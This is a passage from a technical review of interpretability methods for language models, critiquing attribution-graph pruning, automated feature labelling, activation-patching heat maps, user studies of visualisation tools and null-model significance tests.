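| T | 0.90 | 38 |
| A | 0.60 | 63 |
| C | 0.48 | 83 |
| B | 0.30 | 96 |
| E | 0.10 | 100 |

At the default threshold of 80 per cent, only T and A remain, and the diagram shows the token activating A and A producing the answer. It omits C, which supplies four fifths of A's input, and B, which opposes the answer with half of A's strength. A threshold of 85 per cent would restore C, but B would reappear only at 96 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values, and B would then have no influence.

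The running share also counts T, C and A separately even though they lie on one path, so "80 per cent" doesn't mean that the surviving nodes explain 80 per cent of the answer. The team offers that only as a very rough reading.

### From features to boxes

The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers merge related features into supernodes, which become the boxes in the diagram. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They share a box because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

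Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into boxes, but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims about mechanisms. The choice of boxes therefore depends partly on the claim the diagram is used to support. The researchers left readers to judge whether the groups are sensible, and they intentionally didn't measure whether the highlighted subgraph is enough to produce the behaviour. These subgraphs often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

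The layout of the team's intervention diagrams can also mislead. A box's position doesn't correspond to a token position unless the text says so, but readers may assume that a box above a word belongs to that word.

### Which arrows an intervention can test

Researchers test a diagram by changing the features in one box, usually to the negative of their original values, and measuring the other boxes and the output. They keep the attention patterns frozen during the test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct arrow is then almost certain to pass, because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced the arrow. Suppose the diagram shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. Suppressing A will lower B for this reason, so only the effects on C and the word are informative.

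For example, the diagram for "36+59=" in Haiku has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the diagram, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the other paths still supply the tens. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Both results support a separate path for the final digit, but not the exact arithmetic that the first one suggests, and the team warns against reading too much into it.

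The test also leaves the researchers some freedom. They often try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they choose the strength of the intervention partly by what works. Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the answer, and they suspect this is because the graph captures only part of the mechanism.

In a test on 20 prompts, every feature in the graph was ablated and the results were compared with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured effect was 0.72, which is good support for using the scores to rank connections. One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement model's activations changed in much the same direction as the original model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors compounded considerably over later layers. Short connections in a diagram are therefore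 more trustworthy than a chain through most of the network.

### Steps that leave no gap in the drawing

The most serious limit that Ameisen and colleagues describe is the frozen attention. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an attention head can find "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Haiku shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the answer. The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The model answers "B" because of a feature that is active after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

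Error nodes can hide just as much. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graph also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about a well-known person. The graph then omits the suppressed features, even though their inactivity may explain why the model answers. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

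Features may also be narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so a box labelled "say during" in one prompt's diagram may contain different features from a box with the same label in another's.

Finally, the cross-layer transcoder can shorten the computation shown in the diagram. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1 and left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if the model uses that loop.

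Some of these omissions leave no visible gap. The diagram for "Sally" omits the interesting step, so it looks just like the diagram of a simple mechanism.

### Ten thousand nodes for one image feature

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates an image by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains a single feature at one layer, one position and one denoising step. Before anyone looked at a diagram, the team had already discarded weak effects and stopped at 1,000 backward passes through the network. The median graph for a feature in the image stream still had 10,356 nodes.

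The team then merged the copies of each feature across positions, leaving about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning with thresholds of 80 and 98 per cent reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of ten, so a typical final graph has around 400 nodes and 30,000 to 40,000 edges. By the team's measure, pruning raised the average error in the graph's sums by only about 4 percentage points.

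Merging keeps the total effect of each feature but can hide cancellations, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that contributes +5 in one part of the image and −5 in another has a total effect of zero, so pruning would probably remove it, even though it might be what makes the two parts differ. All the error nodes stay in the graph, which is a sensible exception to the pruning rule.

The published case studies are also a selection. The team looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it gave them a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. They therefore didn't choose graphs by their test results, but readers still see only the graphs that had a clear interpretation.

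Their tests are harder to pass than those with frozen attention, because the rest of the image model runs normally after a feature is changed. In ten of the experiments, people labelled pairs of images without knowing which one came from the altered model. With the same number of features changed, those picked from the graph corrected a colour habit of the model more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features picked because they were active at the same time.

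### Counting how often an edge survives

Since the thresholds are arbitrary, an obvious check is to vary them. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes one attribution graph under B different configurations, each with its own threshold for nodes and for edges. The stability of an edge e is the share of configurations that keep it:

s(e) = (1/B) Σ 1[e ∈ E_b]

E_b is the set of edges that survive configuration b, and the bracket equals 1 if e is in that set and 0 otherwise. Parekh sorts all edges that survive at least once into three tiers. Core edges have a stability of 1 and form the consensus circuit, contingent edges have a stability of at least 0.5 but less than 1, and edges below 0.5 count as noise.

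Parekh explains that the formula's consensus is just the tightest graph if the configurations are nested, meaning that every edge in a tighter graph is also in all the looser ones. An edge is then in every graph exactly when it is in the tightest. (The paper says "loosest" at one point, which contradicts its own formula.) Most people would try nested thresholds first. Parekh's example pairs node and edge thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98, and 0.9 and 0.99, and the consensus matched a single configuration on all 50 test prompts.

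Parekh's remedy is to combine different node and edge thresholds, such as a strict node threshold with a lenient edge threshold and the reverse. With nine such configurations, the consensus matched a single configuration on only 8 of 50 prompts for Google's Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

It isn't clear that this makes the consensus much more meaningful. An edge that survives both (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) has passed the strict node threshold in the first and the strict edge threshold in the second. The configuration (0.6, 0.95) applies both strict thresholds and would keep only roughly the same edges, because edge scores change once nodes are removed. So the crossed consensus is probably close to a single strictly pruned graph that isn't on the list.

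### Which CIRCUS result belongs to which setup

The paper reports results from several families of configurations, and they don't all say something about consensus.

| Configurations | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2.5% of edges in every graph, 73% in fewer than half |
| 3 | 20 | rank correlation of 0.29 between stability and ablation effect |
| 3 | 20 | patching recovers 57% of the ceiling, random nodes 20% |
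| 9, crossed | 50 (Gemma) | average overlap of 0.33 between two graphs |
| 25, in a 5 × 5 grid | not given | edges in all graphs have about 70 times the mean influence of edges in one |

The first row may not show that most of a circuit diagram is an artefact of the threshold, because its core has 625 edges, the same number as in a run that Parekh describes as nested. If the thresholds were nested here too, 2.5 per cent is only the size of the tightest graph relative to the loosest, which would have about 25,000 edges, and the 73 per cent are edges that only the loosest graph includes. Adding a fourth, even looser graph could then make the core an arbitrarily small percentage without revealing anything about the model. The paper's headline claim that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all configurations matches the same ratio, 25,000 to 625.

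The average overlap of 0.33 between pairs of graphs from the nine crossed configurations is better evidence that thresholds matter. Overlap is the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two analysts who each chose a configuration from that list would on average share a third of their combined edges. The figure still depends on how far apart the listed thresholds are.

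Parekh patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. It moved by 19.4 when the core's nodes were patched, 6.8 for random nodes, and 34.2 for all nodes in the union, the ceiling. The core's nodes clearly matter to the answer. However, the same experiment appears in the paper's summary of the three-configuration analyses, so the patched "consensus" was apparently the tightest single graph. If so, the result supports strict pruning but doesn't show that combining several graphs helps.

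The other control in this test is puzzling. Nodes chosen to match the core's influence scores recovered only 1.6, less than random nodes did. If influence predicted causal effect well, they should have come close to the core. The core may contain more nodes near the output, where patching has an immediate effect, and a control matched by layer would show whether it does. (The paper gives two p-values for the comparison with these nodes, 0.0004 and 0.0026, both small.)

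The correlation of 0.29 makes it risky to treat stability as a measure of importance. With three configurations, an edge can only have a stability of one third, two thirds or one, so edges tie, which limits how high the rank correlation can go. If the calculation covered every edge in the union, even a perfect ordering would reach only about 0.77, but 0.29 is weak even compared with that limit.

The last row of the table largely follows from the method. Pruning keeps edges with high influence, so edges that survive more pruning have more influence. When the thresholds are nested, an edge's stability is little more than its influence rank, grouped into a few levels.

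The paper's reported scores for influence retained, its main measure, are also hard to reconcile with its definition of the measure as a set's share of the summed absolute edge weights in the full graph. The nested core for Gemma scored 0.82 on average. A random set of the same size, drawn from a union 40 times as large, should hold about a fortieth of the union's weight, yet the core beat it on only 37 of 50 prompts. This makes it unclear what the comparisons measure.

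Parekh describes stability as robustness within the chosen family of configurations, not across all possible ways of pruning. Every configuration starts from the same graph, with the same transcoder, prompt and frozen attention. If the transcoder merges two concepts into one feature, that feature's edges can have a stability of 1 in every family. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds, which suggests that using a second transcoder could change the diagram considerably. Testing paraphrases of the prompt would take less compute. CIRCUS does neither test, and it recomputes so little that it adds only 0.19 seconds to the original attribution run.

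### Labels written by a language model

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, instead. The model describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features.

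A comparison of the groups with human-made ones used two tests on 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In the first, a language model reads a group's description and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In the second, it picks which five of ten text passages activate the group's features.

| Groups made by | Correct feature (%) | Correct passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6 | 81.8 |
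| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random grouping | 22.1 | 54.7 |

The machine-made groups' advantage in the first test is much less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading the same kind of feature descriptions that the test uses, so the features should be easy to sort back. The wrong answer options are also drawn from features left out of every group. When the model sorts all features, those left out are mostly irrelevant and so easy to rule out. In the second test, which is closer to what the features respond to, the machine-made groups are about as good as the human ones.

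Neither test shows that a label describes what the group does on this prompt. GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the three most likely answers. Its instructions are to produce "a cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent" of the prompt, leave out most grammatical features, and drop groups without a clear connection to the reasoning or the answer. These rules are reasonable for a readable diagram, but they also guarantee some of its coherence, which a reader might mistake for a finding.

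The method worked most clearly on a set of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. The label alone would prove little, because a language model that reads the question can easily guess "Texas". On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. People also have trouble labelling arithmetic features. Going by text examples, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5.

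Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, and present two of them. In one, the text reads "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the next word is "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the text doesn't mention water. The team takes this as a sign of planning, since the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". But the features might equally reflect that "North Fork" is a common river name, and a surprising graph is weak evidence by itself when it was picked from 1,000 for being interesting. Suppressing the features and checking whether the later words change would help to decide between the two explanations.

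### Two diagrams of the same prompt

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) label features by fixed rules instead. They test each feature on four or five additional prompts built around the same concepts and record where it is most active. One feature peaked on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

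The automatic diagram of the Dallas prompt puts 458 features into eight groups, while a human-drawn diagram of the same prompt puts 21 features into five. The automatic diagram has a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the human-drawn one, and 53 per cent of the influence between the prompt and the answer passes through its groups, compared with 30 per cent.

Birardi and Paulo then tested both the automatic and the human groups. For each of the other 49 US states, they suppressed that state's groups, amplified the Dallas groups, and checked whether Gemma now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and 38 with the human ones. The other states' groups always came from the automatic method. The intervention never worked with random features, and it worked for at most 6 states with the most influential features, regardless of label.

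This is good evidence that the labels contain information that influence scores lack. But two very different drawings passed the test almost equally often, so we can't infer from a successful intervention whether the mechanism has 21 parts or 458. The result for each state is also the best of several combinations of groups and strengths, although the random controls had the same advantage.

Birardi and Paulo's other results suggest that redirecting an answer to a chosen alternative is a better test than suppressing the original. In three of four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Measuring only suppression would have favoured the random features in those areas. The labelled groups redirected 73 per cent of answers about state capitals and 78 per cent about book authors, but only 42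 per cent about company founders and 19 per cent about painters. They can't tell whether the failures come from the labels, the graphs or the transcoder, and they didn't measure how much the groups depend on the thresholds in their rules.

### An overlay that keeps the omissions visible

A better diagram could keep the readable boxes and arrows and also show what the analyst removed. Line style would show stability, with solid lines for edges that survive every configuration, dashed lines for those that survive at least half, and dotted lines for the rest, or a count of them if there are too many to draw. Width would show the size of the effect and colour its sign. The caption should list the thresholds and state whether they are nested. If they are, it should also explain that the solid lines are just the graph from the strictest threshold. Basing line style on several transcoders or paraphrased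 prompts would be more informative, after matching their features as in the maps of stability across training runs.

Each box would also have a grey stub for the input that the diagram leaves out, divided into error nodes, removed features that excite and removed features that inhibit. In the invented graph above, the default diagram shows only T, A and the output. With stubs, A would be labelled "80 per cent of input not shown", and the output would show 30 per cent from a removed feature that opposes the answer and 10 per cent from an error node. A separate mark should show where an arrow passes through frozen attention, because the diagram can't show why the model moved information between those words.

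Tested arrows need their own mark, with the measured effect next to the predicted one. A filled circle could mean that the measured effect matched the prediction, and an open circle that it didn't. An arrow without a circle would be a prediction from the local replacement model. Direct arrows tested with frozen attention should also get no circle, because those tests could hardly have failed. The "36+59" diagram would then show both the match (98) and the near miss (91).

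Readers should be able to check a box's shared label by clicking on the box to see its features, each with its own description. Researchers should state in the caption who or what wrote the labels, whether the labeller saw the answer, and how many graphs they looked through before choosing this one.

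## Heat maps of interventions and what readers conclude from them

A patching heat map shows measured effects, unlike the arrows in an attribution graph, which are estimates. Researchers replace one activation at a time and colour the matching cell of a grid by how much the output changes. The columns are usually layers and the rows are prompt tokens. Each cell's colour combines many runs of the model and depends on several choices that the reader can't see.

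### One cell of the map

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher measures the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In this invented example, it is +4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run, and the difference rises to +1.2. The cell's score is

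(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.6

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a model that predicts a property of elliptic curves, averages this score over 200 pairs of inputs.

The score doesn't show whether the answer changed. In the example, "Paris" overtakes "Rome" at a score of 3/7, or 0.43. If the two differences had been +1 and −6, "Paris" would overtake "Rome" only at 0.86, and an intervention that scored 0.6 would leave the answer unchanged.

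A patching score divides the change in output by the gap between the clean and corrupted results, so a small gap can inflate it. Suppose nine pairs of prompts each have a gap of 7 and don't respond to the patch, while a tenth has a gap of only 0.2 and its output moves by 0.6, for a score of 3. The average score is 0.30, but the total change divided by the total gap is 0.01. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) handles this by clipping scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Dividing the totals seems safer, since it gives little weight to pairs that the model hardly distinguishes.

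Some cells in a patching heat map are guaranteed to be bright. If the prompts differ in one token and the researcher patches the whole residual stream, restoring that token before the first layer recreates the clean prompt, so the score is exactly 1. The score is also 1 at the final token after the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Tokens before the changed one always score 0, since they can't receive information from later tokens. Readers can learn only from the cells between these, which can show, for example, the layer at which the information moves to the final token.

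### Corruption and direction

In 2022, researchers used such maps to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two kinds of corruption. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, as the earlier work had done, or swapped the subject for a similar one. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

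Adding noise may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. On the indirect object task, the name mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name in clean prompts. Swapping the names reverses their roles but keeps this pattern, whereas noise makes the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible. However, they don't call the peak an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

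The number of layers restored together, called the window, also affects the height of the peak. Restoring several layers at once usually gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time, and the single-layer peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. On a map with five-layer windows, the column labelled "layer 15" shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 17 together.

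Two natural-looking corruptions of the same prompt can trace different information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) starts with "The number of a's in apple is" and changes either the word to "ada" or the letter to "p". Both changes turn the right answer from 1 into 2, but the heat map for the first should show where the model processes the word, and the heat map for the second should show where it processes the letter to count.

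Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two maps may disagree. Suppose the answer depends on two heads that must both work. Restoring only one head in the corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, so both cells are blank, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks it, so both are bright. If one working head is enough, both cells are bright in the first map and blank in the second. A component can therefore still matter when its cell is blank.

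### Metrics and colour limits

A map of probabilities looks sharper than a map of logit differences made from the same runs. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, a logit difference of x gives "Paris" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the first example, cells with scores of 0.60 and 0.20 become 0.77 and 0.13, so the brighter cell goes from three times as strong as the other to about six times as strong.

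Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency in their maps of factual recall. With swapped subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the metric determined which tokens seemed more important.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap, the correct name in the indirect object task averaged a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, which is known to hurt performance, scored −0.022 and missed the study's cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean, but the study did detect it using logit difference.

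A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. Suppose it removes all the model's information about the choice, so "Paris" and "Rome" get equal logits. The difference rises from −3 to 0, and the cell scores 0.43 although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this metric but advise researchers to check the two answers separately as well.

Some heat maps show gradient estimates, which are faster to compute, instead of measured effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with patching results in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, changes to direction words had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their measured effect was negative. The caption should state which method produced the colours.

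Colour limits can also hide whether an effect is positive or negative. Suppose the effects in a map run from −0.4 (harmful) to +0.8 (helpful). If the scale runs from white at the minimum to dark at the maximum, a cell with no effect is shaded a third of the way to dark. If zero and everything below it are white, a harmful effect looks like no effect. A two-colour scale doesn't help if the software puts white halfway between the extremes, at +0.2, because a helpful effect of +0.1 then appears in the colour meant for harmful ones.

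### Current practice

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles many of these choices well. The study patches the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of a 36-layer Qwen model at every token position, using 160 pairs of prompts that lead to a short-term or a long-term choice. It restores both kinds of choice and checks whether the same components matter for both. It also reports the log-probability of each answer alongside the logit difference, which would reveal a patch that only suppresses the wrong answer.

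An effect counts as significant in the study if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, with no correction for testing many layers. Three kinds of activation in 36 layers give 108 tests for each metric, and about 5 of these would pass by chance even if no patch had any effect. The interval also covers only the average effect, so it can exclude zero by a wide margin even when the patch has opposite effects on different prompts.

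### When the average describes no prompt

The table has invented scores for three cells, each measured on ten prompts.

| Cell | Scores on the ten prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Prompts below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ten at +0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | seven at +0.60, three at −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Z | nine at +0.15, one at +1.67 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0 |

All three cells have the same colour on a heat map, and a reader would probably take each to show a moderate effect on every prompt. This is correct only for X. In Y, no prompt scores near 0.30, and the patch pushes the model away from the clean answer on three prompts. More data would not reveal the problem. With 160 prompts in the same proportions as Y, the 95 per cent interval for the mean would be 0.23 to 0.37, which is narrow enough to look convincing.

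*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post from 2024, reports two real cases. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the indirect object task as a whole, but it activated only when the repeated name was the first of the two, as in "John and Mary … John".

The other case concerned steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. The test questions asked about support for gun rights. As the vector's strength increased, the average probability of the intended answer rose in a smooth curve. The curves for single questions were much less orderly, and the post reports that steering had the opposite effect on a "significant fraction" of them. It doesn't give the size of that fraction, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

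In the discussion below the post, its author recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. This would distinguish X from Y but not Y from Z, which have the same variance. The author also warns that searching through many explanations for the variance resembles p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a significant result. A split by sentence template is more convincing if the researcher planned it before seeing the scores.

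When an intervention moves different examples in opposite directions, the variation may be predictable rather than noise. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests whether a method can predict which way each example will move. Its gradient-based predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured patching effects on maths questions and 0.93 on health questions. The paper notes that switching to this question after the average effect has failed changes what the study is testing. But if the direction is this predictable, averaging over the examples discards a real pattern.

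Pooling tokens can mislead in the same way as pooling prompts. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026), a score for how much layers specialise was positive in all three models when the analysis pooled all token types. It was not positive for the tokens that carry content, the ones a reader would care about.

### Evidence on how readers use displays

Much of the research on readers concerns older displays, such as saliency maps, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and drew conclusions from the output that the methods don't support. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues found that ordinary users of text saliency maps believed highlighted words had caused the prediction when the model did not rely on them. Explanations made trust more accurate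 in some later studies and inflated it in others.

Lincroft and colleagues first watched 13 philosophy students use a conventional heat map of a language model. The map used the logit lens, so each cell showed the token the model would predict if it stopped at that cell's layer. Ten had little or no familiarity with heat maps, and the group struggled to connect the grid with the network. Most of those who finished still found something interesting in their own prompts, but they could not tell whether it was true in general.

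The team then built PatchLens, a browser tool that shows a similar grid for each of two prompts. The user patches an activation by dragging its cell from one grid to the other, and a third grid shows the result. For example, moving one layer-20 activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt changes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

In the main study, 61 people without formal training in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to the parts of GPT-2.

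| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The comparison of knowledge is inconclusive. The difference of −1.22 answers has a 95 per cent interval from −2.78 to +0.34, so Transformer Explainer may have taught considerably more, while any advantage for PatchLens is at most about a third of a question. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Leaving out that question reduces the difference to −0.91.

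The large difference in prompts is hard to attribute to the display alone. The PatchLens tutorial suggested in every unit that users try a prompt of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opened with a default sentence that people could edit. Many PatchLens users reused the tutorial's question forms with new content. Lincroft and colleagues similarly conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask.

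Lower mental demand isn't evidence of better understanding. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group rated theirs, but answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the other group's 67 per cent. PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics, while the other group's did so on only one. The team didn't test these differences topic by topic, so they are only a hint of overconfidence.

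The study also provides little evidence on whether people interpret a patch correctly. The knowledge test had to be fair to both groups, so it covered how language models produce text and had no questions about what a patching result means. PatchLens patches one cell for one pair of prompts, so participants never had to interpret an average.

### Preference and understanding in ELIA

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested a web application with three pages, which show a heat map of how much each input word influences each output word, a principal-component plot of tasks, and a circuit graph. A second AI model writes an explanation of each picture. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages, rated them on five-point scales for qualities such as clarity and ease of use, and answered three multiple-choice questions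 about each.

The heat map's ease of use received a median rating of 3, the lowest in the study, while the clarity of the principal-component plot received a 5. But a clarity rating measures how a plot feels to use, and a clear plot can still be misleading, as the parabola from a random walk is.

The test scores can't show which display people understood better, or whether the explanations helped. Novices answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts all of them. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the system made the analyses accessible to beginners. However, questions that almost everyone answers correctly can't reveal a large gap, and no group worked without the explanations. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not significant, but with 18 people it would have to exceed about 0.47 to be significant.

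Some of the explanations could also encourage the mistake that Schuff and colleagues observed. One described the bright words in a heat map as pivotal to the output. ELIA's automatic checker marked this as plausible on the grounds that the words contribute to grammar and coherence. The check didn't use results from an intervention, so it doesn't show that changing those words would change the output.

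### A map that shows disagreement

A better heat map would use white for zero and the same colour limits in every panel, equally far from zero on both sides, such as −0.8 and +0.8. It would mark any cell whose value falls outside those limits. Hatching could cover the cells whose scores follow from the set-up, so that readers don't mistake them for discoveries. The caption should give the corrupted prompt, the metric, the direction of patching and the number of layers restored together.

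Each cell should show how many prompts it includes. Prompts differ in length, so researchers line up their tokens by role. A row for "middle subject tokens" can include only prompts whose subject has at least three tokens. A strong colour in that row may therefore come from a few prompts, while the row for the last subject token includes all of them.

On a screen, clicking a cell could open a plot with one dot per prompt, coloured by sentence template. Selecting a dot would show the whole map for that prompt, so readers could check whether the three negative prompts in cell Y also behave differently elsewhere in the network. In print, a second small map could show the share of prompts that moved in the opposite direction to the average. It would show 30 per cent for Y and zero for X and Z. Z would still need its dots, or at least its median of 0.15, to show that one prompt produced most of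 the effect.

A test of this design should measure what readers predict as well as which map they prefer. Researchers could give one group the ordinary map and another the map with dots, then ask both groups on how many of ten new prompts a given patch would move the model's output towards the clean answer. For cell Y, the best estimate is seven, but people who see only the uniform colour would probably say ten.

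## Testing a picture against chance

A heat map with one dot per prompt shows how much an effect varies, but not whether a network without the claimed structure would give the same picture. Two tests can check this for any kind of display. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) ranks a trained network among random ones. In an older method, statisticians hide the real plot among fakes and ask people to find it.

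### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situation. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a cut-off of p < 0.001, about ten would pass by chance.

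Méloux and colleagues made a neural network version of the dead salmon experiment by giving BERT entirely random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and computed the principal components in each layer. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a label off the activations, also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance.

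These two results probably have different causes. The correlations may partly repeat the salmon study's error. In a grid of 12 layers and 20 components, for example, about 12 of the 240 cells would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Chance doesn't explain the probe's result well, because a lucky fit to one set of sentences doesn't carry over to others. A word stays recognisable after random layers, as in Heap and colleagues' untrained models, so the probe can still detect "awful". The probe found real information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to BERT's training. Correcting for the number of tests, which would have prevented the salmon study's error, wouldn't prevent this one.

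### Ranking the trained network among random ones

The test that Méloux and colleagues propose starts with a number T that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe this could be its accuracy, and for a circuit how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. The researcher computes T for the trained network, then makes B null models that keep the architecture but destroy what training put there. Each null model goes through the whole analysis again, including the training of a new probe. The p-value is

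p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of p count the trained network as a member of the group. If it were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. With 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if the trained network beats them all, and 2/21, or 0.095, if one of them matches it.

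Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each. When classifying the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. When identifying parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

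The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The final layers passed clearly, so those layers add spatial information that the embeddings don't supply by themselves. (The paper gives the embeddings an R² of about 0.12 and says that random layers decrease it to about 0.38, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.)

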